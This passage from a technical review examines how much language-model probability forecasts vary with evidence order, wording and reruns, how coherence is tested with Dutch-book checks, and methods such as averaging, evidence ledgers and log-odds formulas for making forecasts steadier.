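The second-to-last row shows that wording affected individual judges, but the effects differed from judge to judge and mostly cancelled in the average, so wording appears harmless in the last row. Similarly, GPT-5.6-Sol showed no order effect on average for biological claims, even though its answers to individual claims could move by several decibans.

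The shares also understate the noise in a single answer. Differences between runs accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average because the average covers many answers. Messing notes that this noise was large for individual items, which is what matters to a user with one question.

The results depend heavily on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, while all effects of prompt wording combined made up 2.7%. The models' accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. An exam question has a definite answer that a capable model usually knows, so wording is less likely to change the model's answer than in a borderline safety decision.

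In Anand's study, nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. On two well-known benchmarks, differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores. Judges also disagreed about which systems were better, and giving a single judge more questions can't average out this disagreement. On the benchmark MT-Bench, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80. Reruns of one prompt reach the same kind of limit in the worked example.

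In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between texts made up only 13% of the variance in integrity scores and 4% in specificity scores, so these scores depended much more on which model produced them.

However, splitting up models' disagreements can't reveal mistakes the models share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. They split up the squared gap between the two, rather than the ratings, and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of it. The models shared many of their errors, so averaging over all models and prompts would have given a precise but inaccurate estimate.

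Nobody appears to have published a study that splits the variance of event forecasts into order, wording and run. The closest studies each cover part of the problem:

- *CFOs Meet LLMs* and Cao and colleagues repeated their forecasts but did not deliberately vary the order or wording. Only the latter forecast the probabilities of events.
- *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) uses language models to simulate forecasters after press conferences of the European Central Bank. It defines a separate reliability for sampling, prompt and model, changing one and leaving the other two alone. But it applies them to the disagreement among the simulated forecasters, and changing one thing at a time can't detect interactions.
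- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, split forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise.

Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with five scoring rules and collected five forecasts on each of 965 questions about news events. The versions trained on the Brier score and on log loss had almost the same Brier score, about 0.165. But the Brier-trained version improved mainly through better use of information, while lower noise contributed much more to the log-loss version's improvement.

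Noise has a different meaning in that analysis. The method estimates noise from how forecasts relate to outcomes, so it includes any variation in forecasts unrelated to those outcomes. If an irrelevant detail in a question raises the forecast by 10 points in every run, the method can count the rise as noise, while a test-retest study would find no error. A low noise estimate therefore can't replace a study that varies the prompt.

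The missing study would not be difficult to run. With 100 forecasting questions, four orders of the evidence, four wordings of each question and two runs of each combination, it would need 3,200 answers per model. Each piece of evidence would need a date, so that shuffling the list would not obscure when events happened.

### Percentages or log-odds

A researcher has to choose a scale before calculating any of these figures, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model answers two questions twice each:

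| Question | Readings | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% and 55% | 10 points | 1.7 dB |
| B | 1% and 3% | 2 points | 4.9 dB |

The answers to question A vary more than the answers to question B in percentage points, but less in decibans. Both scales are valid, because the importance of a change depends on how the probability is used. A threefold increase in a small probability matters a great deal to an insurer, who might charge three times as much, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

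A single SEM in percentage points also hides differences between parts of the probability scale. In the older models that Zhu and Griffiths tested, repeated answers varied most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. With that pattern, an SEM of 8.4 points averaged over all questions would be too small for a forecast of 50% and far too large for one of 2%. Researchers can instead calculate a separate SEM for each part of the scale, such as below 10%, from 10% to 90%, and above 90%.

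The scale also affects how a decomposition divides the error. If putting the strongest evidence first adds 1 dB to every answer, every question shifts equally on the log-odds scale. In percentages, the shift is larger near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so part of it looks like an interaction between order and question. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the share of variance due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1% when the statistical model used the log-odds of a correct answer.

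Log-odds work well for questions about evidence, because Bayesian updating is addition on that scale and a position effect of 1 dB is the same change in evidence at any starting probability. Percentages are more useful for questions about Brier scores or decisions with a fixed cut-off.

Another problem with log-odds is that they are infinite for answers of 0% and 100%. Researchers often replace these answers with values slightly above 0% or below 100%, as Turtel and colleagues did in training when they restricted forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. If a model answers 0% in one run and 1% in the next, the difference is 10 dB with a lower limit of 0.1% but 20 dB with a limit of 0.01%. A few such pairs can dominate the estimated noise, so the result may depend more on the researcher's choice of limit than on the model.

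## Stability, coherence and accuracy are different things

Suppose that each of 100 events has a 70% chance of happening. A steady forecaster always answers 50%. An unsteady forecaster tosses a coin each time and answers either 55% or 85%. The steady forecaster has no noise but is always 20 points too low. The unsteady forecaster is off by 15 points on every answer, but its answers average 70%, which is correct.

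| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.2100 |
| 55% or 85% at random | 0.2325 |
| Always 50% | 0.2500 |

Even the correct probability scores 0.21, because nobody can know which of the events will happen. The unsteady forecaster scores better than the steady one, and a user can improve its score further by asking several times and averaging the answers. Averaging doesn't help with the steady forecaster, because it gives the same answer each time.

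### What noise costs

A single forecast can be written as *m* + *e*, where *m* is the average forecast over many runs and *e* is the random error in one run. If *o* is the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the squared error is:

(*m* + *e* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + 2*e*(*m* − *o*) + *e*²

Over many runs *e* averages zero, so the middle term disappears, and *e*² averages to the variance. This leaves:

expected Brier score = (average forecast − outcome)² + variance

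A standard deviation of 0.04, about the same as AuditForecast's, therefore adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, whether or not the event happens. This is small compared with a typical score, but not compared with the differences between good forecasters. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found that 1,430 questions were too few to separate four AI agents whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of one another.

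A small average squared error from noise can also hide large errors on a few questions. If each of 50 questions has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average is 0.0016. The average is the same if 48 questions have no noise and the other two each have a standard deviation of 20 points.

How much an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose someone can pay $500 to prevent a possible $1,000 loss, which is worth doing if the loss is more than 50% likely. If the correct probability is 52% and a noisy run gives 48%, they won't pay, and their expected cost rises from $500 to $520. Now suppose the correct probability is 90%, and the model answers 90% in 99 runs out of 100 but 45% in the other. The noise adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score, but the user who gets the bad run won't pay, and their expected cost rises from $500 to $900. Noise near a cut-off reverses many decisions,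 but each reversal costs little if the average forecast is right. Rare large errors can cost much more.

A model with a good Brier score can still give very noisy answers. The variance of its answers can't exceed its expected score, but a score of 0.12 still allows a standard deviation of up to 35 percentage points. A good score doesn't rule out systematic errors either, since the most accurate EDB-Bio model showed a primacy effect.

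### Checking related probabilities against each other

Rerunning a question tests whether a model's answer is stable. Testing for coherence requires different questions whose probabilities have a known relationship. Neither test requires waiting for the outcome.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such relationships. These are three of them, with invented failures:

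| Check | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% and 60% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 50% and 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 60%, 50% and 40%, when the last should be 30% |

The paraphrase check is also a test of stability under rewording, so the two ideas overlap.

One way to measure incoherence is to bet against the forecaster. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 60% should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens. If the same forecaster also gives "not A" 60%, a bettor can sell them both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody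 can make a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence, because a computer can calculate it without knowing any outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues imagine that the bettor trades in an automated market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities. Moving a price from 0.6 to 0.5 earns the bettor ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 if the event happens and ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223 if it doesn't. In the example, the bettor moves both prices to 0.5. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the guaranteed profit is 0.223 − 0.182, or about 0.041. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from a total of 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because they are closer to 100% and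 0%.

The bets can also be spread over time. Suppose a model now gives an event a 60% probability, but the probabilities it would give after each possible result of a coming report average 50%, weighted by the probability it assigns to each result. A bettor sells the model a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor also pays the model 50 cents for a contract that pays out the ticket's new price once the report is published. The bettor uses that payout to buy the ticket back and keeps 10 cents. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most that anyone can extract this way if the model must always be able to cover its largest possible payments. For a 10-point gap, the maximum is about 9% of the model's wealth.

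### Consistency and accuracy in 2024

The models that Paleka and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 52% to 58% of the negation and paraphrase checks.

Forecasters with more violations generally had worse Brier scores. Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. For the conditional check, it was between 0.69 and 0.92. The negation check was less informative, with a correlation of at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting websites but a negative one on questions generated from news articles.

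One reason may be that a bad forecaster can pass some checks. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules, though it fails the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. General ability may also explain part of the correlation, since better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on the MMLU exam, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with the Brier scores.

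If incoherence caused the inaccuracy, removing it should make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they were not reliably more accurate, nor were they reliably more consistent on other checks.

### Steady answers that contradict each other

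Pal and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency in models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared difference between the actual and calculated second answers was 0.06, equivalent to a gap of about 24 percentage points. For the other six models, it was between 0.11 and 0.25, or 33 to 50 percentage points. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra measurements.

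These probabilities came from the tokens T and F, which tend to give extreme values, so some of the incoherence may come from the method.

Pal and colleagues also asked the models to bet on questions from Metaculus, after telling them the market's probability. The models bet in the direction implied by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet in the opposite direction. A model that moved its probability part of the way towards the market's should have bet less, but still on the same side. The direction of each model's bets was fairly steady, with a correlation of about 85% to 90% between bets made to maximize expected money and bets made to maximize the expected logarithm of money. The mismatch between bets and probabilities was only weakly related to accuracy, and some better-calibrated models had a larger mismatch.

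Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give a clearer case of stability without coherence. They showed 15 models a share's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that combine these ranges, each in a separate session.

In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small loss, 38.33% to a small gain, and 81.67% to either of the two. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bettor who splits $1 of stakes equally over the three events can guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents. In general, the guaranteed profit per dollar equals the smallest number d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

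The average profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for gpt-oss-120b, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

For gpt-oss-120b, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so a test-retest study would have found hardly any error. Averaging the five runs reduced the incoherence only modestly, because the contradictions were between answers that the model gave almost every time.

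Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse, in some cases by about a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar added sentences such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompts. The largest increases came from a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% and from one that the user felt optimistic. An anchor can cause incoherence by pulling the probability estimates for an event and its opposite towards the same number. If a model would otherwise answer 30% and 70%, and the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, the answers become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%. The model could still give the same answers in every run if every prompt included the remark.

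### Separating noise from contradiction

Incoherence can also come from noise. If a model's answers to "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" both vary at random, they will rarely add up to exactly 100%, even if their averages do. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated the two causes in seven recent models.

One problem asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from three news sources and their track records. Whether one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful or careless affects how much its report should count. The *law of total probability* requires that:

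P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the sum calculated from its other answers. Potash repeated this in three wordings for some problems, which helps distinguish a contradiction that persists across wordings from random noise. The table gives the results in decibans.

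| Model | Average gap | Noise between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large contradictions can make it bigger than the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. It is also uncertain, with 95% intervals that exclude zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

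Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, so averaging over wordings should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps often stay away from zero, so rewording the question won't fix them. A fixed correction wouldn't help either, because the direction of the contradiction varies by problem. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

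Within every model, problems with larger gaps had less accurate direct answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap can therefore be a sign of a doubtful answer, but you can't tell from it which estimate is wrong. When the two estimates differed widely, Gemini's direct answers were less accurate on average than its sums, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the sums were less accurate.

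A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the truth by 1.5 dB on average, more than four times its average gap. Many of the problems describe reliability in words such as "usually", and a model can interpret these words differently from the problem's writer. If it does so consistently, its answers will agree with each other but be wrong.

Replacing direct answers with sums brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of Potash's cases. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports better results for a different task, in which models estimated how groups of people would respond. Estimates built up from small subgroups often matched human data better than direct estimates for the whole population. The models may contain information about how particular groups respond that their direct estimates don't reflect. Splitting the textile problem into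 parts gives the model no new facts, and each part can introduce another error.

### Forecasts that are lawful but implausible

A set of forecasts can satisfy every law of probability and still be implausible. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8% and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%, so no Dutch book is possible. But the forecasts imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, the chance that it invades Austria is 7/8, or about 88%. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

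FutureSearch used a language model to look for and correct such problems in the forecasts of nine agents. The company measured each agent's consistency by how far the corrections moved its forecasts. The average change was 0.96 points per question for the agent built on Claude Opus 5 and 2.04 points for the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 agent was also the most accurate of the nine, and the Sonnet 5 agent was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

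The corrections improved every agent's Brier score, but only four improvements were statistically significant. The largest, for Sonnet 5, was 0.0031. Removing noise with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points would improve the score by the same amount.

This result differs from the failed repair of GPT-4o-mini, probably because the corrections contain more information. Arithmetic is enough to show that 60% and 60% are incompatible, but recognizing that Austria is an unlikely target takes knowledge of the world. The reviewing model is therefore partly a second forecaster. If it is a good one, the original forecasts that it changes a lot will tend to be less accurate, even if the original agent never contradicted itself. The 0.85 correlation may partly reflect agreement with a competent reviewer. The improvements in accuracy are real either way, but they don't show how much coherence itself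 contributed.

### What a tie with professional forecasters shows

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

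The difference in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The tournament could still have missed a real difference, because results vary so much from question to question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the leading AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

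The tie shows that the bots' remaining errors, from noise or other sources, didn't put their team measurably behind the professionals. It doesn't show that any one bot would give the same answer twice. Suppose each of ten bots has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The noise in their average then has a standard deviation of only 3.2 points, and it adds 0.001 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.01 for a single bot. The team could therefore be accurate and fairly steady even if every member were erratic.

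The bots did less well individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places in the individual ranking. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Even a bot's individual score may overstate how stable its model is, because the bot can query the model several times and combine the answers before submitting a forecast.

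A person who asks a chatbot one question gets one draw from one model, often without the research and averaging that a specialised system provides. They may also ask for a conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander lists these among the kinds of question on which AI forecasters are still unproven. Conditional forecasts are hard to check against outcomes, because if the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to compare them with. A coherence check still works in that case, because the conditional probability has to fit the model's other answers regardless.

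## Ways to make the probabilities steadier

Answers can become steadier with a few more calls to the model, a better prompt, a program that does part of the reasoning, or different training.

### Averaging over orders, wordings and runs

To average well, the user first writes several wordings of the question that contain the same information, and dates each piece of evidence if timing matters. For each run, a program picks a wording, rearranges the evidence and starts a new conversation, so that earlier answers aren't in the model's context. The user averages the probabilities but also keeps the individual answers, because their spread shows how far a single answer could have been from the average. Rerunning an unchanged prompt is easier but reduces only sampling noise.

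Random shuffles work, but in a small number of runs some items may land near the front more often than others. Running the list in its original order and in reverse gives every item the same average position, which cancels an advantage that changes steadily along the list. It doesn't cancel an advantage for items near either end, because the middle item stays in the middle both times. Rotating the list solves this by putting every item in every position once. With five items, this takes five runs, and the program moves the first item to the end before each new run. Using all 120 possible orders would also balance which items come before which others, but it would take 24 times as many runs.

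The user also has to choose a kind of average. Suppose four runs give 55%, 60%, 62% and 65%, and a fifth gives a much higher answer:

| Fifth answer | Mean | Median | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67% | 62% | 72% |
| 99% | 68% | 62% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 68% | 62% | 85% |

The mean of the log-odds changes most, because going from 95% to 99.9% adds 17 dB. A single answer of 100% would make the average 100%.

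The ordinary mean is the safest default. The order-averaging theorem shows that its log loss is never worse than the average log loss of the separate answers, and the same is true of its Brier score. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the same guarantee for log loss but not for the Brier score. This method works best when the errors are symmetric in decibans. If the correct probability is 90% and two orders shift it by 3 decibans in opposite directions, to 94.7% and 81.9%, the mean of the log-odds gives exactly 90%, while the ordinary mean gives 88.3%.

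The median has neither guarantee, and it can jump when the answers fall into two groups. If half of all orders lead to 30% and the other half to 70%, the median of five runs is 30% or 70%, depending on which answer comes up at least three times.

Averaging over runs doesn't remove an error that all the runs share. If a model counts three copies of a news report as three separate reports, or is overconfident however the question is worded, averaging only makes the wrong number more repeatable. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on how much of the error varies between runs. It can be tiny, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B on the MMLU exam.

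### Abstaining when the orders disagree

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, put the same evidence in several orders, both to average a model's answers and to decide whether it should answer at all. For the averaging, they tested two small models on 3,059 yes-or-no questions, with the evidence for each question in 16 orders, which took 97,888 calls in total. They divided each list of passages into six bands and shuffled only within each band, so passages stayed near their original positions and lists of six or fewer passages never changed.

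Averaging across orders lowered the log loss of both models, and weights tuned to favour the better orders improved on the plain average by less than 0.0001 nats. Chlon and colleagues scored the probability of whichever answer the model had rated most probable in the original order, whether or not it was correct, so the gains reflect how much the probabilities varied between orders rather than accuracy.

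Their rule for abstaining compares two quantities. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer in one order. When the correct answer is known, the "information budget" is the average of −ln *q* over all the orders. The requirement depends on the lowest *q* and on a target reliability, which is 95% in their worked example:

requirement = 0.95 × ln(0.95/*q*) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/(1 − *q*))

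The model answers if the budget is at least as large as the requirement. With a budget of 2.0 nats, it answers when the lowest *q* is 0.10, which requires 1.99 nats, but abstains when the lowest *q* is 0.02, which requires 3.52 nats. One unusually low *q* raises the requirement more than the budget, because the requirement depends only on the lowest *q* while the budget is an average across orders. The model therefore abstains mainly when the orders disagree.

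Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 new questions with a specially trained version of Gemma 2 9B, an old Google model. With six orders per question, the test took 3,168 calls, each returning only the probability of a short label. The model abstained on 24.1% of the questions. When it answered, it was correct 80.5% of the time, and its hallucination rate, measured by a separate yes-or-no criterion, was at most 0.7%. The rule made the desired decision, to answer when right and abstain when wrong, for 96.2% of the questions. This share was 94.7% with three orders and 97.1% with twelve, so they suggest starting with three and adding more when the decision is close.

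These results don't carry over to forecasting, because the researchers calculated the budget from the correct answers. In practice those answers have to come from a database, a software test or some other trusted checker, and none of these can supply next year's revenue. The rule can also let a model answer when it is probably wrong. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 10% in every order, the budget is 2.30 nats, which exceeds the requirement of 1.99.

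### Restating and organizing the evidence

Averaging leaves each prompt as unstable as before. A better prompt can sometimes reduce the instability. For example, stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure removed most of the framing effect on advice. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether reorganizing evidence could similarly reduce order effects.

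The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting evidence. In one, a trusted record places a binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, and a report received at 13:00 places it in the lower cabinet at either 08:00 or 12:00. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. To measure the order effect, they swapped the two blocks of text without changing any of the times, and calculated the percentage-point change in the share of scenarios in which the model chose the reported location.

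The researchers also tested whether models used the sources' track records. They presented two sources that disagreed, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and one that had been right in four of eight, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, could name the more reliable source about 99% of the time, but swapping the records changed its choices by only about 1 point.

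For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues inserted one of four texts just before the question:

- a sham, which looked like organized notes and was about as long as the ledger described below, but contained no evidence
- a restatement in prose of the facts about each source, its track record, the quality of its evidence and the times
- a ledger with the same facts, arranged by source and by how the pieces of evidence were related
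- the ledger followed by a rule for weighing evidence

The rule was to consider reliability, quality, independence and timing, not to count repeated reports as independent, and not to let the order of the text alone decide the answer. The table shows, in percentage points, the size of the order effect in three models and the effect of swapping track records in the two larger ones.

| Inserted text | Order, Qwen3.5-27B | Order, Qwen3.6-27B | Order, Qwen3.5-9B | Track record, Qwen3.5-27B | Track record, Qwen3.6-27B |
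|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Sham | 16.0 | 11.7 | 34.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Restatement | 6.6 | 3.3 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Ledger | 2.1 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 1.7 | 1.4 | 26.1 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The ledger and rule together almost eliminated the order effect in the two larger models, but the sham alone produced about 60% of that improvement. Researchers who compared only the first and last rows would have credited the whole improvement to better-organized evidence. The same doubt applies to any remedy that lengthens the prompt, unless researchers also test irrelevant text of the same length in the same place.

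The sham may have worked by separating the last block of evidence from the question, since the two larger models favoured whichever block came last when no text was inserted. Qwen3.5-9B favoured the first block, and every inserted text made its order effect worse. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't directly vary the distance between the evidence and the question.

The content of the inserted text did affect how strongly the models responded to track records. The sham slightly weakened this response in the larger models, while restating the facts and adding the rule both had large effects on it. The rule included an instruction not to rely on order, but it hardly changed the order effect. The ledger reduced the order effect by 4.5 points more than plain restatement did in Qwen3.5-27B, but the extra reduction in Qwen3.6-27B was not statistically significant.

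The effects in the last row are small partly because opposite effects cancel out. For Qwen3.5-27B, the 1.7 points combine a recency effect of 3.3 points in the 300 main scenarios with a primacy effect of 4.4 points in 80 scenarios written in a more natural style. Individual choices may still have changed in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only in scenarios where a trusted record stated the answer for 14:00, since the conflicting scenarios had no official correct answer. All three models were right every time, with or without inserted text, so the remedies could not improve accuracy there. The models also chose between two options instead of giving probabilities. Some stronger models may not need this remedy, since GPT-6 Sol had an order effect of only 0.2 points on the 300 main scenarios without any help.

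### Judging items separately and combining them with a formula

Another approach is to have a program combine the evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one piece of evidence per call and hides the other items and any running estimate. The model describes how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table turns the description into numbers. For one type of question, strong support means that the item has a probability of 0.85 if the answer is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.7, or 7.5 dB. The prior comes from historical data where possible, and otherwise from a separate call without evidence or from a neutral starting point.

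The simplest form of the formula is Turing's sum of log-odds, with one term for each item of evidence. Shuffling the list can't change the answer if the judgments of the items stay fixed. AuditForecast uses a similar formula, but its model sets the multipliers after processing the other evidence, so order can still affect the multipliers.

Order can also affect the answer through the steps around the formula. LEAP uses at most six pieces of evidence and keeps one from each group that shares a source. If a program kept whichever piece came first, shuffling the list could change which evidence it used, and therefore the answer. Chen and colleagues did not test reordering. They ran their whole evaluation five times, and the average scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01, but this doesn't show how much the forecast for a single question varied.

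They did measure accuracy, on 347 questions that included forecasts and factual puzzles. Compared with asking for a forecast from all the evidence at once, LEAP raised the share of correct answers in all five models, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. The Brier score improved in three models and was slightly worse in the other two. A smaller test on 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini compared methods that used similar amounts of text:

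| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one call | 5,733 | 0.269 | 18.4 points |
| Same, with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 15.1 points |
| Same, average of two runs | 11,753 | 0.250 | 14.7 points |
| LEAP, one judgment per item | 5,869 | 0.222 | 12.2 points |
| LEAP, repeated judgments | 11,508 | 0.206 | 8.8 points |

Averaging two runs barely helped, while judging the items separately helped a lot and cost almost the same as one ordinary call. Both results come from a small sample of sixty questions. *BayesPath* (2026) reports a similar advantage in classifying tissue images. Combining a series of observations with a Bayesian formula that corrected for their reliability was more accurate on average than asking a language model to keep and update the probabilities itself.

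A formula passes on any mistakes in its inputs. If a model describes an item as strong support when it is worth only 2 dB, the final answer is 5.5 dB too high, whatever order the evidence comes in. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model was asked how high Apple's share price would go on 23 January 2026. It read an analyst's long-term target of $190 as an estimate of that day's price, when the shares were trading at about $250. A safeguard rejected the number because it was more than four standard deviations from the prior.

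A wrong prior can cause more error than any single item because it affects every answer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a formula whose prior, 89.8%, came from training data where one outcome was far more common. The test sample was balanced, so the correct prior was 50% and the formula started 9.4 dB too high. Brier scores rose from about 0.20 to 0.45, much worse than always answering 50%. A simple average of the same judgments kept the model's original calibration. Omitting the prior can also increase error. When Chen and colleagues removed it from LEAP, the Brier score rose to 0.281, worse than asking for everything in one call.

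Researchers can measure the strengths instead of using a fixed table. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes estimating how often each kind of source supports a claim when it is true and when it is false. If a source supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its support is worth 6 dB and its lack of support −6 dB. Adding these terms gives the correct posterior only if the sources are independent once we know whether the claim is true.

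### What the independence assumption costs

Suppose three websites repeat one report that a model rates as strong support. The formula adds 7.5 dB three times and raises a probability from 50% to 99.5%, although one report justifies only 85%. To prevent this, LEAP prompts the model to name the source behind each item, then groups items with the same source. Without the grouping, LEAP's calibration error on the 60 questions rose from 8.8 to 15.8 points, and its Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.230.

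Grouping can also discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues calculated how much each of three fixed rules adds to the best possible expected Brier score in their artificial cases, which have three reports from each of two sources. The table shows these increases, and its first column gives the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source.

| Correlation | Count every report | Count each source's earliest report | Count each source's majority |
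|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Taking each source's majority verdict is a good compromise in these cases. It also doesn't depend on the order of the reports, whereas counting only the earliest report does. If a source's reports are yes, yes and no, the earliest-report rule counts it as a yes or a no depending on which arrived first. So a fixed formula gives the same result in any order only if it treats the items symmetrically.

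### Training for accuracy or for stability

Training could make a model steadier without extra calls each time someone uses it. The usual method is to train with a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the correct probability. The Brier score and log loss are both proper. If the correct probability is *b* and the model answers *q*, the expected Brier score is:

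*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

A forecast's expected Brier score combines unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome with error in the forecast, and training can reduce only the error. Disagreement between orders adds its variance to the score, just as noise between runs does. For two orders that give *q*₁ and *q*₂, the variance is (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²/4, so a gap of 20 points adds only 0.01. The outcome of a single event changes the score far more, since a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Detecting such a small penalty during training therefore takes many examples.

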